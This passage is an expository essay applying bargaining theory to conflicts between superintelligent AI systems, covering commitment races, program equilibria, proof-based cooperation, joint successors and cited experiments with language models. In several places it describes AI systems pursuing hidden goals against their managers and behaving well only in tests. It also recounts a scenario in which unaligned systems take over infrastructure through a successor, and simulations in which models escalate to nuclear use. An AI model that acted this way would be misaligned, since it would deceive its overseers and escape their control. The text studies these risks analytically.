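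Greater intelligence could make this problem worse. States usually gain on each other over years, whereas one AI system might overtake another within weeks if it found a way to improve itself. A system that foresaw being overtaken would have little time to act. F could reduce the danger by giving up part of its new strength, for instance by handing G some of the generators. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can have good reason to do this. An advantage in software is harder to hand over, because F could keep a copy.

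An advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose F wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first, and G wins with probability 0.5 if it does. F will then refrain from a surprise attack only if peace gives it more than 70 units, and G only if it gets more than 40. Together they need more than 110 units, but there are only 100. In general, no peace can sustain itself when striking first, rather than second, improves a side's expected result by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

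Promises of future cooperation do not help here, because the victim of a successful attack may not survive it. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough to cause a war alone. Europe's powers, for example, had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thought such advantages more often narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other problems worse. Whether that would hold for AI systems depends on whether one could disable another too quickly for it to respond.

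Some disputes are over things the parties cannot divide, such as a single control centre that only one system can run. Fearon was sceptical of this explanation because states can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If a lottery gave F the control centre with probability 0.6, F could expect 60 points and G 40, which is better for both than fighting.

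Whichever system lost the lottery would want to ignore the result, because accepting it would leave the loser with nothing, while a fight would still give it an average of 30 points if it were G or 50 if it were F. For reasons like this, Powell (2006) argued that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war and that political scientists should treat them as a commitment problem. A superintelligence might invent cleverer ways to divide things or take turns, but these would help only if the parties kept to them.

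AI systems may be able to make much stronger promises than people can, perhaps by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Clifton gives reasons why this ability might come too late. Early systems might be able to start a destructive fight before they can design such a successor, or they might know how to design one but fall behind a rival while doing so. A partial improvement could also backfire, because a system that becomes better at proving it will carry out its threats may make more of them.

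### Commitments that clash

Promises can also cause a fight by being too strong. In the original dispute, F expects 50 points from fighting and G expects 30. Suppose they would normally settle on 60 units for F and 40 for G. Before they talk, each system can change its own code so that it will fight rather than accept less than a fixed amount, which is 65 units for F and 45 for G. The table gives F's result first and then G's.

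| | G stays flexible | G insists on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| F stays flexible | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| F insists on 65 | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

If only one system binds itself, it gains 5 units, because the other still prefers the smaller share to a fight. If both do, their demands add up to 110 units and they fight, although each would have been better off with the 60:40 deal. Binding itself is the better choice for either system if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to have done the same. If each puts that probability at 40%, both bind themselves and end up fighting.

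The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI systems that judge actions only by their consequences could face pressure to commit themselves before their rivals do, like drivers in a game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both throw it out at once. A system of this kind gives in to a credible threat because fighting would leave it worse off, so others gain by threatening it early. It therefore has a reason to commit itself before it has learned much about its rivals, and even before it has thought carefully about which commitment to make.

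Well-intentioned AI systems could still go to war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and the changes they made to themselves lock them into war. Kokotajlo argued that the stakes justified more work on the problem, but did not claim that this outcome was the most likely.

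In reply, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that only foolish agents would give in to whoever committed first. He proposed that an agent should sometimes refuse an unfair demand, just often enough to remove any gain from making it. Suppose G considers 60:40 fair and F demands 65. G could agree slightly less than two thirds of the time and fight otherwise. F would then average just under 60 points, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than 60. G would fight less often over a smaller disagreement. If F sincerely thought 62 was fair, G could accept five times in six.

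This policy softens the clash between different ideas of fairness but does not remove it, because G must still fight in some cases. Yudkowsky also conceded that he did not know how to resolve the underlying problem. A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), made a bolder claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), but its author soon added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining hope was that systems could stop a small overlap between their demands, such as the 10 units between F and G, from turning into a disaster.

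Greater capability can therefore make a fight less likely or more likely. A person who vows never to accept less than 65 can usually back down later, but a program may be able to make the vow irreversible. Although a superintelligence would understand the danger of a race far better than a person would, G may still have to choose before it can find out whether F has already committed itself.

### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

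So far each system has cared only about its own points. If F and G also want each other to do badly, the range of possible settlements shrinks. Suppose each system subtracts some fraction of its rival's points from its own. If that fraction is 0.5, F would value an outcome of 60 for itself and 40 for G at 60 − 20 = 40.

| Weight on the rival's points | F needs at least | G needs at least | Width of the bargaining range |
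|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, each system cares only about how far it is ahead or behind, so the 20 points that fighting destroys no longer matter to either of them. A fight leaves F ahead by 20 points on average, and so does a 60:40 deal. Any division that increased F's lead would put G further behind by the same amount, so the two have nothing to gain by settling.

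Training could accidentally produce AI systems that want to harm their rivals. If developers keep the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can do well by harming others as well as by improving its own result. For example, it might give up 5 points on sabotage that makes its rival lose 10. Clifton compares this to the way evolution may have favoured spite in some animals. He thinks pure spite, in which a system wants only its rival's loss, is unlikely. But mild spite could still turn an uncertain negotiation into a fight, because it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and so leaves less room for error.

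A preference for risk has a similar effect. Suppose F values x units of power at x²/100 points, so 100 units are worth four times as much to it as 50. F still expects 50 points from a fight, but it would now need about 71 units to get the same value from a settlement, and G will not give up more than 70. Fearon set this possibility aside for states because few leaders seem to have been so keen on risk. We can't infer AI systems' attitude to risk from the history of states.

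More intelligence would not remove any of these preferences. It would make a spiteful system better at harming its rivals, and the system would have no reason to regard its spite as an error. Whether AI systems had such preferences would depend on how people or earlier AI systems had trained them.

### Who could call off the dispute

The remedy for the same dispute over electricity could depend on where the systems' goals came from. If G faithfully serves a grid company and F a group of transport firms, the dispute is between those organisations. Their managers could agree on 60:40 and instruct the systems accordingly, provided they could still make the systems obey.

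The people who direct AI systems can also create the obstacles to agreement that the systems might otherwise avoid. If the transport firms tell F never to accept less than 65 units, and the grid company tells G to hold out for 45, the systems inherit incompatible commitments. The firms might also forbid F to reveal their fuel reserves, so G would have to guess F's strength. The firms might even want a fight if households would suffer most of the harm. Fearon noted that leaders sometimes start wars in which the harm falls on soldiers and citizens, but he left such cases out of his analysis.

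If the systems have goals of their own, an agreement between their managers may not settle the dispute. The grid company might accept 40 units while G secretly wants more to run additional copies of itself. G's managers, like F, would then have to work out what G wants and what it would do to get it. They might not learn that their agreement had failed until F's depots lost power.

Systems that share a goal have nothing to bargain over, but their actions can still conflict. If F and G are both trying to keep the hospitals open, each might send its only repair crew to the same substation, leaving another without a crew. A short message would prevent this. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would go to war merely because they failed to coordinate, and superintelligences could exchange far more information than diplomats can. Such mistakes are most likely when there is no time to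 communicate or when neither system detects the need to.

Researchers demonstrated the problem with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars move to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without this training. The failure came from combining two sensible rules, and testing either model alone would not have revealed it.

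### Harm that no system chose

The driving experiment comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, summarised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025). The full report distinguishes miscoordination between systems with shared goals, conflict between systems with different goals, and collusion, in which systems cooperate when people would not want them to. It also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Three of them correspond to obstacles in the bargaining theory: unequal information, difficulties with commitment and trust, and competition that favours undesirable behaviour.

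The other four concern interactions among many systems. A small change in their connections could alter the behaviour of the whole network. Systems that adapt to each other could enter a feedback loop. A group could acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, and attackers could exploit weaknesses that exist only because the systems work together. Fearon's theory barely covers these dangers, because it describes two parties that each decide whether to fight. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in February 2025 that most of the dynamics in the report had not yet emerged.

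Simple programs had already formed a feedback loop in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, in what is now called the flash crash. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators said a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

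Automated trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

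The 2010 flash crash could happen without any of these programs aiming to cause it. G and F could fall into a similar loop if F charged its batteries whenever it expected a power cut and G announced cuts whenever demand rose, since each precaution would trigger the next. But the programs of 2010 followed narrow rules and could not discuss what was happening, while a capable G might ask F why it was charging its batteries. The crash therefore does not show that superintelligences would do the same. It does show that automated systems can do serious damage before people have time to understand it, and that a crude safeguard can work if people install it beforehand.

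### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested how AI language models behave in simulated disputes, though the models are far from superintelligent and the stakes are imaginary. In GovSim, a benchmark that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Each model could gain by taking more, but the resource would collapse if they all took too much. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. Later models may do better, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

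The same incentive appears in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In 2025, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had AI models play repeated versions of this game, recording nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini model exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result, and Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. Systems from different companies could therefore behave differently in the same dispute.

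In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then tested newer models in a much more elaborate setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to full nuclear war.

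Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they chose in 6.9% of cases. Payne suggests that training may have made the models better at escalating than at giving way, or that they treated any concession as too damaging to their reputation.

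Several results resemble the obstacles in Fearon's theory. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once it moved to the middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible but still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh.

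Deadlines made a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually by holding back while they escalated, but won six of its eight games with a fixed last turn. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out. A safety test with no time limit could therefore have been misleading about how GPT-5.2 behaves when time is running out.

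It is hard to infer from this how AI systems would behave with real power. Payne told the models what kind of leader they were playing and described one leader as unpredictable, so a model that acted unpredictably in that role was partly following its instructions. The models were also trained on many texts about nuclear strategy and may have reproduced the reasoning in them. Payne acknowledges that he could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario, because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios.

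The format may also help explain why no model made concessions. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, much like the case where F and G care only about their lead over each other. A model that treated the crisis as a contest had little reason to settle for a moderate share. Two systems dividing electricity would usually have more to gain from a deal, and they might lose years of trade by fighting. An experiment closer to that situation would reward each model only for its own result, let some pairs make binding agreements, and compare how often pairs fought with and without such agreements.

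## How AI systems could settle disputes without a third party

Binding agreements would remove several of the obstacles to peace between F and G, but each side needs good reason to believe that the other will keep its word. States and firms usually rely on inspectors, courts or the fear of losing future business, but AI systems might not need these. An AI system could show its rival its code, hand over a copy of itself for testing, or change its own code so that it has to keep a promise. The two systems could even build a new one together to carry out their deal.

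Researchers have proved that some of these methods work for simple programs under ideal conditions. Whether they would work for superintelligences is conjecture.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose F and G have agreed to share the scarce electricity and to keep trading fuel and spare parts. Each can keep the deal or cheat. The table gives F's score first and then G's. The payoffs come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016).

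| | G keeps the deal | G cheats |
|---|---|---|
| F keeps the deal | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| F cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains a point by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would each get if neither cheated.

Now suppose each system submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other before it chooses. F and G could both submit the same program, which keeps the deal if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both programs would then keep the deal. If G submitted anything else, F's program would cheat, leaving G with at most 1 point. Neither side can gain by changing its program, even if they meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

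In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium. The identical-program test is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

The test is brittle. If G's engineers added a comment to the code, which has no effect on what the program does, F's program would cheat because the code no longer matched. Two programs that followed the same rule but were written in different programming languages would also cheat each other. F and G might come from different suppliers, so their programs would probably differ in many such ways. A list of acceptable programs would help only with programs that somebody had examined beforehand.

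### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the test for sameness with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, reads the other program and looks for a mathematical proof that the other will keep the deal with FairBot. FairBot keeps the deal if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never keeps the deal with a program that will cheat it.

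When two FairBots meet, they both keep the deal, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is harder to predict. Each FairBot needs a proof that the other will keep the deal, so both seem likely to fail to find one and then cheat. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form "if X has a proof, then X is true". Such a sentence sounds harmless for any X. But Löb showed that if a set of axioms can prove it for some X, the axioms can also prove X itself. Let X be the statement that both FairBots keep the deal. The argument then runs as follows:

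1. If X has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other keeps the deal.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof keeps the deal. So if X has a proof, X is true.
3. Anyone can establish steps 1 and 2 by reading the two programs, so the axioms can prove them.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove X. Both FairBots find the proof and keep the deal.

This simple version gives the programs unlimited time. Critch proved a version for programs that give up after checking every proof up to a fixed length, if that limit is high enough. The two programs can use different programming languages and even different axioms, so relying on proofs is much less brittle than testing whether the programs are identical.

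A small change to the rule can reverse the result. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a program that keeps the deal unless it finds a proof that the other side will cheat. Two copies with enough time to search will cheat each other, even though the program looks more generous than FairBot and a designer who trusted intuition would choose it. If a proof existed that both cheat, both would find it and cheat. By Löb's theorem, this means that the proof does exist.

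A program that always keeps deals can also be exploited. FairBot keeps its deals with such a program, which Barasz and colleagues regarded as a waste. They designed PrudentBot, which cheats such a program but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If G's program kept every deal regardless of what F did, F could use a program like PrudentBot to cheat G and still cooperate with more careful rivals.

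### Checking that the code is real

F could show G a FairBot but run a different program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyzed this problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They assumed that each side can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, and that neither side chooses its program at random. They proved that the stable outcomes are then the same as if neither side could read the other's code, so both sides cheat in the prisoner's dilemma.

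AI systems may be able to cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. Each program received a hint about which program it faced, and the researchers varied how much of the uncertainty the hint removed. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that their opponent was one they would cooperate with. No population reached full cooperation when the hint removed 47% of the uncertainty, but every one did at 48%. When programs needed only 50% confidence, removing 14% was enough. Programs that demanded certainty needed a hint that removed all the uncertainty.

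These thresholds depend on the eight programs, so we can't use them to estimate how much G would need to know about F. But they suggest that a slight loss of transparency could end cooperation abruptly.

G could test F by giving it a thousand invented disputes and watching what it did. But if F could tell the tests from the real dispute, it could behave well in every test and cheat in the real one. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the problem of AI models that can recognise when people are evaluating them.

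Hardware might offer better evidence. A chip could keep a signed record of the software it runs, and G could inspect the chip for tampering. That would still cover only the chips G knew about. A copy of F in a hidden data centre would not be bound by the inspected copy's promises, so G would need to account for nearly all the computing power F could use.

### Systems too complicated to read

Genuine code can also be unreadable, because modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers rather than a list of rules. The proofs about FairBot concern programs a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect such programs to large neural networks.

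A system that can't interpret its rival's program might still be able to simulate it. But if F's and G's programs each simulated the other to predict its choice, every simulation would start another, without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simple way to avoid this. With a small probability, say 5%, a program keeps the deal without simulating the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice.

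When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that keeps the deal outright. Each program further up the chain copies that choice, so both sides keep the deal. If each program has a 5% chance of keeping the deal outright, a chain contains 20 programs on average. A program that always cheats would do worse, because the other program would keep the deal only 5% of the time. The cheater would average 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 points, compared with 2 for keeping the deal.

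A third participant makes this much harder. If C joined the deal and every program simulated both of the others, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially. Simulating a superintelligence even once could take about as much computing power as running it. F might also refuse to give G a copy that G could search for weaknesses. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes more generally that revealing a model's source code may be impractical, and that different systems may have incompatible ways of committing themselves.

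F and G could avoid exposing themselves by writing the deal into a short program that both can read and giving it control of the switches and fuel valves. They would then need to check only the program and the equipment, which should be far easier than checking a superintelligence. But either could still attack the equipment later, or build its own power lines to bypass it.

### Revealing a secret only under a promise

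F may also have information that it cannot safely reveal. In the earlier example, G thought there was a 25% chance that F was strong, and G's best choice was to offer 30 units, which led to a fight whenever F was strong. If F's strength came from a flaw that G could repair, F could not safely prove that it was strong.

Businesses have a similar problem when they sell information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but the inspection gives it away. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with describing this problem in 1972. Firms use confidentiality agreements to deal with it, but these require monitoring and can lead to lawsuits.

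DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied programs that reveal private information only on certain conditions. Applied to the dispute between F and G, the method would work like this:

1. G submits a program that will give F 75 units if F proves it is strong and 30 if it does not. The program also prevents G from using the proof for anything else until the deal is complete.
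2. F's program reads G's program and releases the proof only if it finds that promise.
3. G's program checks the proof and allocates the power.

| | G makes one final offer of 30 units | F reveals its strength conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Weak F | 30 | 30 |
| Strong F | 70, after a fight | 75 |
| G's average result | 55 | 58.75 |

A weak F gets the same as before, while G and a strong F both gain because they no longer fight. A weak F can't claim 75 units because it can't prove that it is strong.

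DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general theorem about such methods. It gives demanding conditions under which the parties can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. An outcome is efficient if no other would be better for everyone, even judged with all private information known. For the theorem to apply, each side must be able to check what the other reveals and see that the other's promises are binding. Each side must also expect at least as much from the settlement as it could secure by itself, given what it knows about its own strength. The theorem shows that an efficient settlement can be stable, but not that the parties will find one or agree on which to choose.

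Some secrets would be much easier to prove than others. F can demonstrate a software flaw by exploiting it, but it would struggle to prove that it is willing to endure a six-month blackout, because that willingness might depend on everything it values and expects.

AI systems could check each other's secret evidence by using copies that are later deleted. G could send a copy of itself into a sealed computer to examine F's evidence, let the copy report only "strong" or "weak", and then delete the copy. A human inspector who promised secrecy would still remember the evidence. F would still need to be sure that the computer was sealed and that the one-word report was true.

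### Building a joint successor

F and G could make their deal harder to break by building a new system, S, and handing it control of their equipment and computers. S's goal would be to deliver 60 units of power to F's customers and 40 to G's. People who write about AI sometimes call this a value handshake, because the new system pursues a compromise between its builders' goals.

F and G need to word the compromise carefully, because the weights in a combined goal can be very different from the shares that result. If they tell S to maximise 0.6 times F's points plus 0.4 times G's, S will give all 100 units to F, because each unit adds 0.6 to the total if it goes to F and only 0.4 if it goes to G. To get a 60:40 split, they could write the shares into S's goal directly, or have S maximise F's points raised to the power 0.6, multiplied by G's points raised to the power 0.4.

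A joint successor, S, could solve the problem of shifting power. In the earlier example with two winters, G attacked at once because it could not trust F to hand over 40 units in the second winter. If S controlled the generators by then, it would deliver the 40 units no matter how strong F might otherwise have become.

The handover is the dangerous time, because if G gave up its equipment first, F could keep its own and seize the rest. F and G could reduce this risk by each handing over a tenth of their equipment at a time, so that neither was ever far ahead. Even then, S would have to become strong enough to defend itself before F and G became too weak to punish cheating.

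*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional deal of this kind. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a common successor called Consensus-1. The two countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that reveal tampering and run only Consensus-1. As they verifiably destroy the old chips, Consensus-1 takes over the infrastructure. It serves a compromise between the two AI systems, neither of which is aligned, although people believe it will serve both nations.

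The story illustrates an argument for such a deal but is not evidence that one will happen. A war would destroy resources that both systems could use, and if their successor runs on hardware that both have inspected, neither has to rely on the other's later promises. The scenario's most doubtful assumptions are that the AI systems can build a very capable system with exactly the goal they agreed on, and that each can confirm the other has not hidden a loophole in it. People have not solved this problem for the AI systems they build. A superintelligence might do better, but it would be checking the work of a rival about as intelligent as itself.

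Timing could also prevent a handover. If F and G needed a year to learn how to verify a successor but could cripple each other within a month, they would face eleven months of danger with weaker safeguards. In the example with two winters, a verification method available only in the second winter would come too late to stop G from attacking in the first. Until they could verify a successor, F and G might have to rely on small exchanges and on each keeping the ability to retaliate.

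### Making a failed negotiation less costly

Even if F and G trusted each other perfectly, they could still disagree about which deal to choose. Once AI systems can use programs to make promises that depend on each other, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. In the original dispute, that includes every division that gives F between 50 and 70 units. F could submit a program that accepts no less than 65 units, and G one that accepts no less than 45. They could then end up in a fight even if each understood the other's program perfectly, particularly if both had raced to commit first.

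A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement guarantees this no matter how the parties would otherwise have acted. F and G can accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair or on which of them would have backed down. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022.

For example, F and G could agree to hold a lottery for the 100 units instead of fighting if their demands clash. F would win with probability 0.6, the same as in a fight, but each side would lose only 1 point in the process instead of 10. F could then expect 0.6 × 100 − 1 = 59 points and G 0.4 × 100 − 1 = 39, compared with 50 and 30 from a fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls a step like this renegotiation. Each program first works out what would normally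 happen, and if the result would be wasteful, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

The lottery has a catch, which the table of possible demands makes visible. It again gives F's result first.

| | G stays flexible | G insists on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| F stays flexible | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| F insists on 65 | 65, 35 | 59, 39 with the lottery (50, 30 with a fight) |

The lottery is a safe improvement only if it doesn't change what F and G demand. When a clash meant a fight, F did better to give way if it expected G to insist, because it got 55 points instead of 50. With the lottery, F gets 59 by insisting even if G insists too, so it should insist whatever G does. The same is true of G, so they would always end up in the lottery, and each would get a point less than from the simple 60:40 deal. If G would have backed down under the threat of a fight, the lottery would leave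 F 6 points worse off.

F and G could achieve this by having separate programs negotiate for them. They would build these programs to treat the lottery exactly like a fight, with scores of 50 and 30. The programs would then make the same demands as before, but a clash would do less real harm. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original work was about programs of this kind. Tobias Baumann had proposed a similar idea, called surrogate goals, in 2017. For example, a system might be built to care about a worthless token as much as about a power station, so that a rival would threaten the token and do no real damage if it carried out the threat.

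Each side would have to verify that the other's negotiator treated the lottery as a fight, because F would gain by secretly using one that didn't. The method therefore makes it less necessary to agree on a fair deal, but the sides would still have to read the negotiators' code.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for changes that keep the incentives intact without requiring special negotiators. In one example, a version of Chicken, the second player can also concede outright, which gives the first player 8 points and the second player nothing. The second player would normally never do this.

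In one method, the players first promise to carry out the actions and payments they have agreed for each possible result. They then choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If the first player dares and the second swerves, for instance, the second concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8 points in return.

| Choices on paper | Points in the original game | Points under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
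| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the choices compare with each other as they did before, and no result is worse for either player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people or programs will play two games with the same structure in the same way. They found that, in randomly generated games, such improvements were substantially more common when players could pay each other.

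Their method would not help F and G with the demands in the earlier table. Three of the four outcomes already share out all 100 units without waste, so no change could make both sides better off. Any formula of this kind that leaves those three outcomes unchanged must also leave the fight unchanged. So whether a safe improvement exists can depend on the details of the dispute and on which promises the parties can make.

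The parties could also disagree about the odds in the lottery that replaces the fight. F might want a lottery that it wins 65% of the time. An obvious compromise is to use each side's odds of winning the fight, but the two sides may not agree on those odds.

### Tests with language models

Language models can already take part in simple games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand a program's strategy by reading it. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative strategy names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the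 names in the code with meaningless text.

An error in about one case in eight would be far too many if a single mistake could let a rival disable the electricity grid, though it might be acceptable in a game that players repeat many times. The test programs were also much simpler than an AI system, but newer models may read them better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players did not substantially outperform their opponents. The cooperative players lost only a moderate number of points to exploitation.

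The researchers used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types of player spread, and the results depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the players that simply maximised their score displaced both other types. A safety test that used only the prisoner's dilemma would not have shown this.

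The programs used each other's code less than the theory might suggest. They inspected it most in the first stage and then relied increasingly on how the opponent had behaved. Some of the cooperation therefore probably came from repetition, which also helps people cooperate, rather than from transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a study by Hutter (2020) in which transparent agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation.

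*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other players' strategies approximately, as a practical substitute for formal proof. This could work where a proof isn't feasible, but it loses the guarantee that protects FairBot, so a rival could write a program designed to be misread.

AI models have also begun to help write the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote out their theory in Lean, the proof-checking language. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, and Lean checked every theorem. This suggests AI systems may soon be able to prove a great deal about short programs, such as one that controls the switches under a deal between F and G. It is much weaker evidence that they could prove anything about each other. The experiments with Kimi K2 also left out the hardest part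 of the problem, because the researchers ran exactly the programs the players had shown.

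## Mediators, arbitrators and enforcers for disputes between AI systems

If G and F cannot verify each other's programs, they could turn to a third party. A mediator would help them reach a settlement but could not impose one. An arbitrator would make a ruling that both had to accept. An enforcer would force either of them to obey a settlement or ruling.

C, the system that runs credit, could do any of these jobs in the dispute over 100 units of power. As mediator, it might talk to G and F separately and suggest 60 units for F and 40 for G, which either could reject. As arbitrator, it would study their claims and announce a division that both had promised in advance to accept. As enforcer, it would cut off credit to whichever system took more than its share. But C has lent money to both, and if F owed it four times as much as G did, C would have a reason to favour F.

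| What the job needs | Mediator | Arbitrator | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified parties | Whoever can agree to a deal | Every system that the ruling covers | Also the location of each system's copies and equipment |
| Evidence | Whatever the parties choose to reveal | Enough to judge both sides' claims | Proof of who has obeyed |
| A standard to judge by | Only what both sides find acceptable | A contract, a law or an agreed rule | The settlement or ruling |
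| Consent or jurisdiction | Consent throughout | Consent in advance, or a law that covers both | Authority that a party can't withdraw when it loses |
| Power to enforce | None | None of its own | Enough to make disobedience a bad choice |

An arbitrator can settle some disputes without an enforcer. F and G would both rather accept a ruling that gives F between 50 and 70 units, which is their bargaining range, than fight. But if the arbitrator decides that homes and hospitals must have 55 units, F is left with 45 and would get 5 points more on average by fighting. To make F obey, an enforcer would have to threaten it with a loss of more than 5 points, or more than 10 if F thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment.

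### How a mediator can help, and the limit

Suppose F would accept as little as 50 of 100 units and G as little as 30, but neither knows the other's minimum. Neither wants to reveal its own, because the other would then offer exactly that. Each could tell a mediator its minimum in confidence. The mediator would then split the remaining 20 units equally and propose 60 for F and 40 for G.

But F gains by exaggerating. If it claims to need 60 units and G tells the truth, the mediator will propose 65 for F. If G also exaggerates and claims to need 45, their claims will total 105 units, and the mediator will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

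*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no procedure can fully solve this problem in a simple kind of trade. A seller owns one object that cannot be divided, such as a spare transformer that G might sell to F. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The possible values overlap, so either side might value it more. Both report their values to a broker, who decides whether the sale goes ahead and at what price.

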